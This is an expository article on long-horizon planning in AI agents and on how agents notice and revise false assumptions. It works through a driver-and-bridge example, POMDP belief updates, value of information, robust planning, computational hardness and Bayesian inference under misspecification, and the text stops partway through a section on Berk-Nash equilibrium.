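# Long-horizon planning in AI systems and their ability to question their own assumptions

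## Plans, world models and assumptions

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for results that come many steps, or a long time, later. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on it for decades, at first with programs that searched through lists of permitted moves. Most of the work now concerns agents that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Such an agent may spend hours on a piece of software or a research question. Its plan rests on many assumptions, some of which will be false from the start or become false while it works. An agent may be good at making long plans but bad at finding its own false assumptions, so the two abilities need separate evidence.

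### A journey over a bridge

A driver has to reach a town before its pharmacy closes at six. The short road crosses a river on a bridge, and the long road goes through the hills. She chooses the short road, buys enough fuel for it, and tells the pharmacist to expect her at five.

Her plan is the course of action meant to take her from where she is to where she wants to be. A state describes the situation at one moment, including only what affects what can happen next. Here that includes the car's position, the fuel in the tank, the time, and whether the bridge is open. The horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, an action's consequences matter to the plan. Buying fuel has a long horizon here because the amount she buys in the morning determines whether she can still turn back in the afternoon and take another route.

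To choose between the roads, she has to predict what would happen on each. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. Hers is partly a map and partly knowledge she has never put into words, such as that wet roads are slow. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the agent's actions affect that change. Some researchers use the term only for a function learned from data that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The wider sense is more useful for language-model agents because many of them have no separate component of that sort.

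An assumption is a proposition that the plan depends on and that the agent treats as settled, whether or not it has ever stated it. For example, a driver whose route crosses a bridge may assume that the bridge is open without ever saying so. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. They defined an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and called it important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans. They also found that organisations rarely write such assumptions down, so somebody has to extract them from documents and interviews. A later RAND book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

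Strategic reasoning means choosing early actions for their later effects, including how others will respond. The driver's call to the pharmacist is an example, since a pharmacist who expects her may keep the door open a few minutes longer. If the radio announces that the bridge is closed, other drivers will crowd onto the hill road. To foresee this and turn off before they do, she needs a model of what other people know and want. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that agents keep such guesses about their partners in an explicit record, separate from the language model, with the evidence for each guess and its uncertainty. Guesses about other people are also assumptions, and an opponent may benefit from making them false. Dewar and colleagues, writing for an army, therefore wanted warning signs that an enemy could not fake.

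### State, parameter and structural uncertainty

The driver may not know whether the bridge is open today, but she knows what would follow in either case. This is state uncertainty, meaning that she knows how the world works but not which situation she is in. An agent can represent this uncertainty as a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given what the agent has seen and done. Planning theory provides methods for calculating what to do based on such a distribution.

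Suppose next that the highway authority closes the bridge whenever the river rises above a certain height. The driver knows this rule but not the height. She has parameter uncertainty, meaning she knows the form of the rules but not their numerical values. She could look at the bridge to see whether it is open now, but she would learn little about the height. She would need records of river levels and closures over many days to estimate it.

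Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the model's form, or its list of possibilities, is right. The driver considers two possibilities, that the bridge is open or that it is closed. But it may be open in one direction only, or only to people who booked a crossing, and there may be a ferry half a mile downstream. She has not assigned these possibilities any probability because they are not on her list.

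The computer scientist John McCarthy made this point in 1980 with an old puzzle, which he discusses in the "Missionaries and Cannibals" section of his paper on common-sense reasoning. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking upstream and crossing by a bridge. After the questioner rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When he is told the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak, have no oars, or meet a sea monster. The puzzle mentions none of these possibilities, but its wording doesn't exclude them.

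McCarthy thought that people solving a river-crossing puzzle settle on the normal reading first and usually never list other possibilities, such as bridges and sea monsters, let alone assign them probabilities. He therefore thought that calling these possibilities improbable missed how people reason. Convention lets puzzle solvers ignore whatever the text leaves out, but on a real river bank it is only a conjecture that other possibilities can be ignored. Statisticians call it misspecification when the truth is not among the hypotheses an agent considers, and planning under misspecification needs its own theory.

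Whether an uncertainty is about parameters or structure depends on the agent's model as well as on the world. A driver who knows that bridges have weight limits, but not the limit of the bridge ahead, is uncertain about a parameter, while a driver at the same bridge who has never thought about weight limits has a gap in the structure of her model.

### Four steps in questioning an assumption

McCarthy's solver also shows the danger of too much doubt, because a traveller who must rule out leaks, missing oars and sea monsters before setting out will never cross the river. Dewar and colleagues limit the search to assumptions that are important to the plan and could plausibly fail within its horizon. Questioning such an assumption takes four steps, and an agent can fail at any one of them while being competent at the others.

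1. *Hold the assumption as something that could be false.* A driver who fails only here sees the barrier at the river, believes it at once and looks for another way. But she bought fuel for the short road, and the hill road is now out of reach.
2. *Notice evidence against it.* Another driver knows that the bridge sometimes closes, filled her tank in case it did, and would turn round without complaint. No car has come the other way for twenty minutes. She sees the empty road and doesn't connect it with the bridge.
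3. *Revise the belief and what depends on it.* A driver reads a sign that the bridge is closed and decides that workmen forgot to take it away last week. Or she accepts the closure and turns for the hills, but goes on expecting to arrive at five and so never rings the pharmacist. The general name is belief revision: giving up or changing a held belief, and whatever the agent inferred from it, in the light of new information.
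4. *Change the plan.* A driver tells her passenger that the bridge is closed and that they will be late. At the fork she carries on towards the river.

An observer cannot tell from the outcome of the journey which step failed. Several of these drivers arrive late, and a driver who would have failed at all four steps still arrives on time if the bridge is open. To locate the fault, the observer needs to know what the driver checked before leaving, what she saw on the way and what she then believed.

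Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed a close forerunner of this scheme for software in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005). They wanted artificial agents to notice when something is amiss, assess the anomaly and guide a solution into place. In their example, a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race run by the US military's research agency, kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If the vehicle had been predicting that it would move forward, they argue, it could have detected that it was not doing so. Noticing a problem therefore requires a prediction to compare with events. They add that noticing is useful even when the agent cannot find the cause, since it can still ask for help or turn to other work.

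Their loop begins with an anomaly, but it is useful to treat an assumption as possibly false before anything goes wrong. Dewar and colleagues list what a planner can do at that stage. A "signpost" is an event, chosen in advance, that shows an assumption becoming more vulnerable, such as a report of heavy rain upstream. A "hedging action" prepares for the assumption's failure, such as filling the tank before a drive. A "shaping action" tries to influence whether the assumption fails. Setting out before the river rises comes close to this.

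### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, in small units called tokens. The text it can read at a given moment is its context, and the context window is the maximum combined length of the context and the continuation. A file outside the context affects what the model writes next only through whatever the model learned from it in training.

The model needs a harness to act. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action and observation. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the work may stop. The agent is the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

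*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works through a task. Suppose an agent of the same design has to arrange a delivery to the town across the river. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's surroundings and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and usually writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to look up the route. If it writes a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

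In the basic design, the model's output determines when the work is finished. A builder can add a verifier, which checks whether the agent accomplished the task, but *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) does not include one among the required parts of a harness.

A long task produces more text than the model's context window can hold. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the context's length after each tool result and, past a threshold, starts compaction, which replaces the context with a summary so that the agent can keep working. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool outputs, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back later, or hand part of the work to a sub-agent that returns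 only a short summary. Anthropic warns that compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later.

### Where the agent's assumptions are

In the delivery example, suppose the map tool returns the short road and its length. The map has no information about closures, but the model writes, "The short road is open, so the parcel will arrive at five." The sentence stays in the context, where the model reads it at every later step alongside the map result. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a growing context combines evidence about past states with the agent's own intermediate judgments, and it becomes hard to tell which facts still hold and which inferences still have support. After a compaction, the summary may read "route: short road, open" without the map result, which was the only sign that "open" was a guess.

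Other assumptions come from the user's request or a tool's output. The Codex harness labels each item in its prompt with a role, such as developer, user or assistant, which determines how much weight the item should have. But the roles rank items by authority rather than accuracy, so a user's mistaken remark that the bridge is open outranks the model's correct doubt about it. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating its plan, with one field for the plan and one for an explanation. Neither field is specifically for the plan's assumptions or how sure the agent is of them.

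Corrections accumulate in the same way. When the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place, because reusing the unchanged start of the conversation makes each call to the model much cheaper. The model has to work out that the later message replaces the earlier one. This is easy for a directory but harder for a conclusion the model drew thirty steps ago from a fact that has since changed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the harness's goal as supplying everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A harness with this goal will still supply a false assumption that nobody has noticed, because the assumption looks useful.

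Some of this text also can't be inspected. Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning, but the full reasoning is encrypted, as is the content of the item that its current form of compaction returns. A chain of thought may not report everything that drives an action, and some assumptions are never put into words. The method in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), built for simulated household tasks, therefore starts by extracting the assumptions that a model's reasoning leaves implicit. The network's internal activity may encode something like a degree of confidence, but the usual harness doesn't record it.

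A classical planner is a program that receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In McCarthy's puzzle, the state can be three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The planner searches for a way from 331 to 000. Everything it relies on is written in the description it receives, where anyone can read it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) connects a language model to a task of this type, where one tool call returns the current state and another lists the actions, so the model can check a doubtful fact with a single call. But a planner cannot consider anything its description leaves out, such as a leak in the boat, which the three numbers cannot represent.

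A learned simulator is a neural network trained on many examples of what follows what, so that it can predict possible futures. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns such a model without being given the rules and searches through the futures it predicts. The simulator's assumptions are stored in its numerical weights, so nobody can look up a particular one. But it makes definite predictions, and *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) points out that engineers can train and test these against what happened. A language agent's expectations are mostly implicit in its model and in the text it has written, and the agent's basic loop has no step that compares them with events.

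The difference is greatest at the third step, revising what depends on a belief. If an engineer changes "open" to "closed" in a classical planner's starting state and runs it again, every action that needed the bridge drops out of the plan. In the language agent, the arrival time in one message and the fuel estimate in another stay unchanged, and the model has to identify them as outdated. Luo and colleagues propose giving the agent an explicit record of the current world, with a source and a degree of confidence for each entry. The model still writes the entries, so its mistakes can get into the record, and a second component in their design checks each update against the evidence.

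## Planning theory when the agent knows what it is unsure of

Planning theory is most complete for an agent that has a correct list of what might be true and a probability for each item. For example, a driver might know that a bridge on her route is either open or closed, how likely each is, and what would follow. She can then calculate whether to check before setting out and how much a check is worth. The same theory covers uncertainty about a model's parameters. But even an agent with a correct list can go wrong by being slightly too sure of a fact or by searching too extensively through an imperfect model.

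### Decision processes and belief states

The basic model is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For example, a driver who knows her position, her fuel and the time doesn't need to remember how she got there.

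A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, over either a fixed number of steps or an endless future. With an endless future, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward once for every step the agent waits for it. The discount factor acts as a soft horizon. A reward twenty steps away counts for 12% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and 82% at γ = 0.99.

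Finding the best policy takes little compute when the agent can see the state. On the last step, the agent should take the action with the largest immediate reward. Once a computer has calculated what each state is worth with one step left, it can find the best action with two steps left, and so on back to the start. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) states that the running time grows in proportion to K⁴ if the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are all at most K.

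In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation instead, such as a sound or an empty road. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability it assigns to state s. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief b′:

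b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over the old states s predicts how likely each new state is before the observation arrives. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Leaving out the prediction is an easy mistake, and it gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their own algorithm made this mistake.

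Suppose the driver is 95% sure that the bridge is open, and then notices that no car has come the other way for twenty minutes. If that happens 20% of the time when the bridge is open and always when it is closed, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for open and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for closed. Dividing both by their sum, 0.24, gives a 79% probability that the bridge is open and a 21% probability that it is closed, up from 5%.

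An agent that keeps its belief state up to date can discard the rest of its history without loss. Future observations and rewards depend on the past only through the present state. The past is therefore useful only for what it reveals about that state, and the belief already contains this. Kaelbling and colleagues use this fact to turn the POMDP into an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs. The value of a belief is then

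V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where r(b, a) is the immediate reward averaged over b, and b′ is the belief after observing o. This equation has no separate category of action for gathering information. Driving and telephoning are both actions, and each may change the world, the belief or both.

An agent needs a probability distribution over the possible states, not just the single most likely one. A driver who is 79% sure that the bridge is open should act differently from one who is 99.9% sure, though both agree about the most likely state. Marking each fact as known or unknown, as some older planning programs did, also leaves out too much. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent that is fairly certain of the combination to a lock and may reasonably try it before looking it up. A language-model agent's transcript contains the history but usually no such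 distribution, and Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two transcripts supporting the same belief can lead a model to different actions.

### What a check is worth

The short road takes 2 hours if the bridge is open and 10 if it is closed. The detour takes 4 hours either way. A call to the highway authority takes 15 minutes and gives a reliable answer, after which the driver takes the faster road. The probability that the bridge is open is p.

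| Choice | Hours if open | Hours if closed | Average hours at p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight | 2 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Take the detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Call first | 2.25 | 4.25 | 2.35 |

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it checks a fact before acting. When p, her confidence that the bridge is open, is above 0.75, she would go straight if she didn't call. Ignoring the time it takes, the call then saves 6 hours if the bridge is closed and nothing if it is open, so its value is 6(1 − p) hours. At 95% confidence that is 18 minutes, and the call takes 15, so it saves her three minutes on average. The two are equal when 1 − p is 1/24, or p is about 95.8%. Above this, the call takes longer than it saves on average, and at certainty it saves nothing.

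A little overconfidence can therefore make it seem rational not to check. Suppose the bridge is open on 95% of days but the driver is 97% sure it will be open. She calculates that the trip takes 2.24 hours on average if she goes straight and 2.31 if she calls first, so she doesn't call. Her only mistake is the two-point overestimate, and it adds just three minutes to her average trip. But if the true figure were 80% and she were still 97% sure, she would make the same decision and lose an average of 57 minutes a trip, and nothing in her calculation would prompt her to look into it.

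The confidence at which checking stops being worthwhile also depends on how serious a failure would be. If arriving at a closed bridge meant a journey of 54 hours, she should call unless she were more than 99.5% sure that the bridge was open. An agent that skips checks at a fixed level of confidence will check too much when mistakes are minor and too little when they are serious.

Complete certainty is a worse problem. If the driver is certain that the bridge is open (p = 1), the call has no value, however bad a closure would be. Later evidence cannot correct the belief either, because the update formula multiplies by the old probabilities. If the bridge's state does not change during the journey, a closure with probability zero stays at zero however many empty roads the driver sees.

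When checks are unreliable, an agent may need several. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent must choose between two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door is worth −45 on average. An agent with one action left should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure of the tiger's side. Hearing the tiger once on the left makes it 85% sure, and hearing it there twice makes it 97% sure. Over a long horizon, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

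### Unknown parameters as hidden state

So far the driver has known how often the bridge is open. If she doesn't, she has parameter uncertainty, and she can handle it by treating the unknown number as part of the state. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes this method. Each state becomes a pair, such as "the bridge is open today, and it closes on 5% of days". The driver can observe only the first part. The second stays fixed, and each day's observation is evidence about it. The result is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

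For example, a driver may start by treating every closure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She then needs to remember only how many days the bridge was open and how many it was closed. After n open days and no closures, her probability that the bridge is open the next day is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 95% after 18 days and 23/24 after 22 days, which is exactly the break-even point for calling. From the 23rd day on, she should go without calling. This calculation assumes that the closure rate is fixed and that there is no connection between one day and the next. If her 23 days were all in summer and the river floods in autumn, her counts will not reflect the flood risk.

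Once the unknown number is part of the state, learning about it becomes part of the plan. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a value equation in which an action's value includes the value of the belief it leads to. A driver who makes the journey every week may benefit from trying an unfamiliar road once, because she can use what she learns on later trips. On a single trip the experiment could waste time, so a longer horizon is a reason to explore more. The same approach also works for agents that cannot see the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a version that keeps a joint belief about the hidden state, the transition probabilities and the reliability of the observations.

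These larger problems can be solved exactly only in a few special cases. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduces an approximate planner that draws one set of rules at random from its current belief, simulates one episode under those rules, and records the total reward. As the planner repeats this process, each set of rules influences the estimate in proportion to its probability, and the planner never has to apply Bayes' rule within a simulated episode.

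Guez and colleagues proved that the planner's values approach the ideal ones as the number of episodes grows. On a standard maze task it scored 965, compared with 671 for the best rival they ran themselves. An older method had a published score of 818, reported without timings. On the easiest task the planner beat the runner-up by less than half a percent. Posterior sampling, a method that needs less computation, draws one hypothesis at the start of a real episode and acts on it throughout. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version for language models in which a written summary of what the agent knows replaces the probability distribution.

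### Planning without trusted probabilities

A driver who doesn't trust her probabilities can compare the outcomes alone. If she chooses by the worst case, she takes the detour, which takes at most 4 hours, compared with 4.25 for calling first and 10 for going straight. Calling has a longer worst case than the detour because she may learn that the bridge is closed and have to take the detour anyway, fifteen minutes later.

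The regret of a choice is the time it wastes compared with the best choice for the bridge's actual condition. Under the minimax regret rule, the driver picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Going straight can waste 6 hours if the bridge is closed, and the detour can waste 2 if it is open. Calling wastes a quarter of an hour in either case, so she calls. Under the worst-case rule she would not call, because that rule doesn't count the hours she could save if the bridge is open. Neither rule uses p, so both avoid the error of the driver who was 97% sure.

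Robust decision processes apply worst-case reasoning to transition probabilities. Garud Iyengar published a theory of them in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The designer specifies, for each state and action, a set of probabilities that might be correct. The planner looks for the policy that does best against an adversary who always chooses the worst probabilities in the set. If the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, the backwards calculation for ordinary decision processes still works, except that the planner finds the worst probabilities for each action before it picks the best action. For several common kinds of set, this adds little computation.

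Such a plan becomes more cautious as the set grows. Suppose the driver knows only that p lies between 0.90 and 0.99. The worst value is 0.90, at which going straight takes 2.8 hours on average and calling first takes 2.45. Planning for that value corrects her overconfidence, and she calls first, which is also the right decision at the true value of 0.95. If she allows every value from 0 to 1, she becomes too timid and always takes the detour.

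The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it is too cautious, and this becomes more serious over long plans. If the worst case is chosen separately at every step, the plan has to allow for every bridge on a long route being as unreliable as the uncertainty set permits, even though the driver is unlikely to have overestimated the reliability of every one.

Researchers face the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything out while learning. A conservative method treats actions missing from the records as bad. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead for keeping several hypotheses about the environment, all consistent with the records, and treating such actions as uncertain. When the agent later acts, it tries one of these actions if the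 expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from trying it, which is the same test the driver uses to decide whether to make the call. The paper cites results showing that such policies do strictly better than fixed ones in simple choice problems. The argument is weaker where one bad trial can do irreversible harm and the agent's estimate of that harm is unreliable.

### How search finds a model's errors

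A planner that searches for the best plan tends to find plans that its model overrates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's rating of each is off by an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest rating, which is the one with the most favourable error. On average, that rating is too high by about 1.54 standard deviations of the error, or about 2.5 with a hundred plans.

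Suppose the driver is choosing among ten roads that all take 4 hours, and her estimates have a standard deviation of half an hour. If she picks the road with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 3 hours 14 minutes on average. She will probably arrive later than she promised, although no other road would have been faster.

The choice itself gets worse when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose the driver knows that one road takes exactly 4 hours. Ten unfamiliar tracks take 5 hours each, and her estimates of them have a standard deviation of one hour. About 82% of the time, at least one track will look faster than the road, and if she trusts her estimates she will take it and lose an hour. More search makes this worse, because every additional track is another chance of a large error. Longer horizons have a similar effect because they increase the number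 of possible plans. Ten forks in a row with two branches each give 1,024 routes. These routes share stretches of road, so their errors are correlated and the overrating is smaller than for 1,024 separate roads.

An ideal Bayesian planner would avoid the problem by treating each estimate as noisy evidence and adjusting it towards what it expected beforehand, adjusting the least reliable estimates most. It would need to know how unreliable its model is for each plan, and a single neural network trained to predict what follows an action does not usually provide this information.

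Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, often use an ensemble to get this information. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to agree in situations that are common in the data and differ elsewhere, so the amount of disagreement is a rough measure of ignorance. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), researchers first represented this kind of uncertainty with probability distributions over a network's weights, but this was hard to scale, so later work, including that of Chua and colleagues in 2018, approximated the distribution over the environment's dynamics directly.

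A planner can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the networks disagree. This keeps the search close to the data, but it brings back the objection about timidity, because the planner avoids everything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes NEUBAY, which uses an ensemble without any penalty. It picks one network at random at the start of each imagined run and keeps it throughout, whereas earlier methods could switch networks at every step. Each run therefore takes place in one consistent possible world. The agent has a memory, so it can learn to work out from early events which world it is in. Those events would be much less useful for predicting later ones if the rules changed at every step.

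*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a similar ensemble for several agents acting together, and proposes a way to measure the ensemble's reliability before any agent learns to act. The measure is the average discrepancy between the networks' predictions and the true environment, over the situations in the recorded data. But a search can reach situations outside that data, and a good score on the recorded data is little evidence of accuracy there. Networks trained on the same data can also agree with each other and all be wrong.

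### How hard the calculation is

An agent with a perfect model may still be unable to compute the best plan. Long-known algorithms solve ordinary decision processes in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the partially observable version with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Almost no researchers expect a fast general method for these problems.

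Planning is hard partly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. An agent with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step has 10⁴⁰ possible histories after twenty steps. Planning over beliefs avoids listing them, but Dobson and colleagues explain that a sufficiently fine grid over all possible beliefs also grows exponentially.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely could not in general follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it acts. Training a neural network is computation in advance, so this limit applies to trained agents as well. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee even a near-optimal policy, unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are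 false. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that considering only policies with a short description makes the problem somewhat easier, though still very hard.

With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, as Chattopadhayay and Halder note. No algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Kaelbling and colleagues report that, for discounted rewards, a long enough finite horizon gives the optimal value to any desired accuracy. This is compatible with undecidability because the undecidable question requires an exact comparison with a threshold, which no approximation can resolve when the true value might lie exactly on the threshold. Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable in general.

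These results are about the worst case. They rule out an efficient method, on any computer, that guarantees near-optimal plans for every problem. They don't show that a particular agent will plan badly on the tasks people give it, which may have much more structure than the hardest cases. So the general hardness of planning is a poor explanation for a language-model agent's failure to check an assumption, especially since deciding whether to check can take only a few lines of arithmetic, as it did for the driver deciding about the phone call.

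Recent theory identifies some conditions that make planning easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm for problems in which different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. Dobson and colleagues use a weaker condition, which is that the agent can guess the state from its latest observation and be right with at least some fixed probability ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is one half, the probability that at least one of any seven guesses is right is above 99%. The agent doesn't know which guess is right, but it can track how long ago the last correct guess is likely to have been. This estimate and the recent history together summarise its belief well enough for a near-optimal plan.

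Quasipolynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size K, it may mean about K raised to the power log₂K, which for K = 1,000 is roughly 10³⁰ steps, against 10³⁰¹ for 2 to the power K. Golowich and colleagues also proved that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can do substantially better on their class of problems. The results therefore don't provide a practical planner, but they do show that informative observations help. Both algorithms need observations that regularly reveal something about the true state, which a designer can often arrange, but neither restricts how the world changes. In Dobson and colleagues' example, a parent cannot change how a baby's hunger develops but can measure how much milk it drinks.

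## Planning theory when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses

Planning methods that assume the agent's list of hypotheses includes the truth still run when it doesn't. The update formula still returns probabilities that add up to 1, and the agent can still pick the action with the best expected result. But under this kind of misspecification, more evidence can make the agent more confident in something false. Statisticians, logicians and economists have proposed several remedies, most of which need an outside source to supply the missing hypothesis.

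### Becoming sure of a false hypothesis

Suppose a driver crosses a river by car ferry. She believes the ferry company runs either a small boat, which has room for her on 20% of mornings, or a large boat, which has room on 60%. At first she thinks the two are equally likely. In fact the company has bought a third boat, which has room on 50% of mornings.

Over 100 mornings she gets a place 50 times. Each place multiplies the odds in favour of the large boat by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half. Fifty of each give odds of 1.5⁵⁰, about 640 million to one. But these odds only compare the two boats. The small boat fits the record very badly, and all the probability it loses goes to the large boat because that is the only other hypothesis.

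A simple check would have made her suspicious. If the large boat were running, she should have had about 60 places, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 50 is about two standard deviations too few. The large boat would give her 50 places or fewer in only 2.7% of such records. As the record grows, her confidence rises much faster than this warning sign:

| Mornings | Places | Odds for the large boat | Shortfall in standard deviations |
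| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 640 million to 1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 200 | about 10³⁵ to 1 | 4.1 |

The trip takes 2 hours if she gets a place on the ferry, 6.5 hours if she doesn't, and 4 hours by the detour. She puts her chance of a place at 60%, which gives the ferry an average of 3.8 hours, so she takes it. The real average is 4.25 hours, so her mistake adds 15 minutes to the average trip. She could ring the company and ask which boat is running. When she calculates the value of that information, the call helps only if the answer is "the small one", so she expects it to save about nine millionths of a second. In fact the company would tell her about the third boat, which her calculation doesn't include as a possible answer.

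### Berk's theorem

The statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens in general. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, an agent's probabilities end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. These are the hypotheses on the list that are closest to the truth, however far away that is. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For independent observations it is

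d(θ) = E[ log q(y) − log p(y | θ) ]

where q(y) is the true probability of observation y, p(y | θ) is the probability under hypothesis θ, and the average is over observations as they really occur. It is zero if θ is exactly right. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the probability of θ after n observations as approximately

p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ p(θ) exp{ −n (d(θ) − d\*) }

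where p(θ) is the starting probability and d\* is the smallest divergence on the list. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.0204 for the large boat and 0.2231 for the small one. The difference is 0.2027 per morning, or 20.27 over 100 mornings, and e to the power 20.27 is again about 640 million.

The formula depends on how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one, but d\*, which measures how wrong the best one is, cancels out. Updating within a fixed list of hypotheses therefore cannot reveal that all of them are wrong.

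Berk also showed that the probabilities need not settle. If the third boat had room on 38.7% of mornings, the small and large boats would be equally far from the truth. After 100 mornings, the driver's odds would favor one boat or the other by more than 300 to one in about half of all cases. With a long enough record, she would change her mind again and again.

Adding hypotheses doesn't remove the problem if the truth is still not among them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. Gelman and Shalizi add that the closest hypothesis may be wrong about the quantity the agent cares about, and may not even give the best predictions.

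Gelman and Shalizi object that reserving some probability for "none of the above" is more than a small technical fix, because the agent then has to decide how probable the data are if every hypothesis on its list is false. Suppose the driver gives 5% to "some other boat" and splits the rest equally. If she treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for that boat, her record raises the 5% to 9%. If she instead treats every sequence of places and refusals as equally likely, her record raises the 5% to 45%. Neither choice would let her learn that a boat is always full on market days.

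When agents have to predict each other, they may be unable to form a complete list of hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe this as the "grain of truth" problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in that class may lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses about him is correct.

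### Plans that produce their own evidence

The ferry driver's choices did not affect what she saw. Usually an agent's actions determine which evidence arrives, and a plan can then hide its own error. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's result to this case. For a single agent their measure of distance becomes

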